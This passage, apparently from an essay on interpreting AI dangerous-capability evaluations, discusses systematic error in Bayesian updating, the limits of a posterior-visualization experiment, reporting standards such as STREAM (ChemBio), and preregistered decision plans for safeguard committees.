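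The simple displays also omit systematic error, which can reverse whether the test or the prior contains more information. Suppose the original reader thinks the 40-task test could be off in either direction, by an amount with an SD of 10 points. The prior then contains 1.8 times as much information as the test, rather than half as much, and the best estimate falls from 40% to 31%. The change is greater for 2,000 passes in 4,000 tasks. If the reader ignores systematic error, the test contains 200 times as much information as the prior, and the best estimate is 49.9%. If the reader allows for the same systematic error as before, the prior contains 1.3 times as much information as the test, and the best estimate is 33%.

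An evaluator could add a second slider on which readers state how far off they think the test might be. Readers would have to set it before seeing the score, because otherwise a manager who dislikes a result could dismiss it by claiming the test might be far off. Readers would also need a way to say whether they expect the score to be too high or too low, since weak elicitation makes a score too low.

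The experiment does not show whether the posterior visualization teaches people anything. Kim and colleagues scored participants against the same answer the visualization had just shown them, so someone could have got a perfect score by copying it, without understanding why the sample size mattered. A test of understanding would need to remove the visualization and show participants a new result.

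For AI evaluations, copying might be good enough, as long as every important result came with the display and the model behind it was sound. But the participants were online workers with nothing at stake. Professionals might use the aid better because they care about the answer, or resist it because they trust their own judgment more than a formula.

### Counts, checklists and plans

Some simpler remedies need no personal prior. Miller suggests printing the number of questions beside each test and the standard error in parentheses under each score. If the questions come in related groups, the number of groups should be printed too. This takes almost no effort, and in Vivalt and Coville's study, showing sample sizes brought the prices online workers would pay for evidence closer to the Bayesian prices. But sample sizes alone are a weak remedy, because in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the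 people who saw a point estimate with its sample size were the least likely to end up near the correct mean.

Evaluators can also report more about their evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, with examples of good practice. It is meant to give outsiders enough information to judge an evaluation's quality. They need this information before they can decide how much systematic error to allow for, but they still have to do the updating themselves.

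Decision-makers can rely less on updating well after a test if they decide beforehand what each result would change. NAAIMES describes preregistration, a version of this for evaluators, as best practice. Evaluators plan and approve their experiments and draft the report of results before they start work on the model.

The three committee members could likewise agree before the test to add safeguards after 20 or more passes, add none after 11 or fewer, and run another 100 tasks if the score falls in between. The extra tasks would be most useful in that range, because that is where the members' priors lead to different decisions. The plan would also prevent a sudden change of policy between 14 passes and 15, which are nearly the same evidence.

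Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment had no decisions to make, so the case for such plans rests on reasoning rather than on the experiment's results. Plans also require decision-makers to know which tests will matter, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify them. Even a good plan can fail if the test is broken, so the plan should name someone who doesn't know the score to judge whether the test works.
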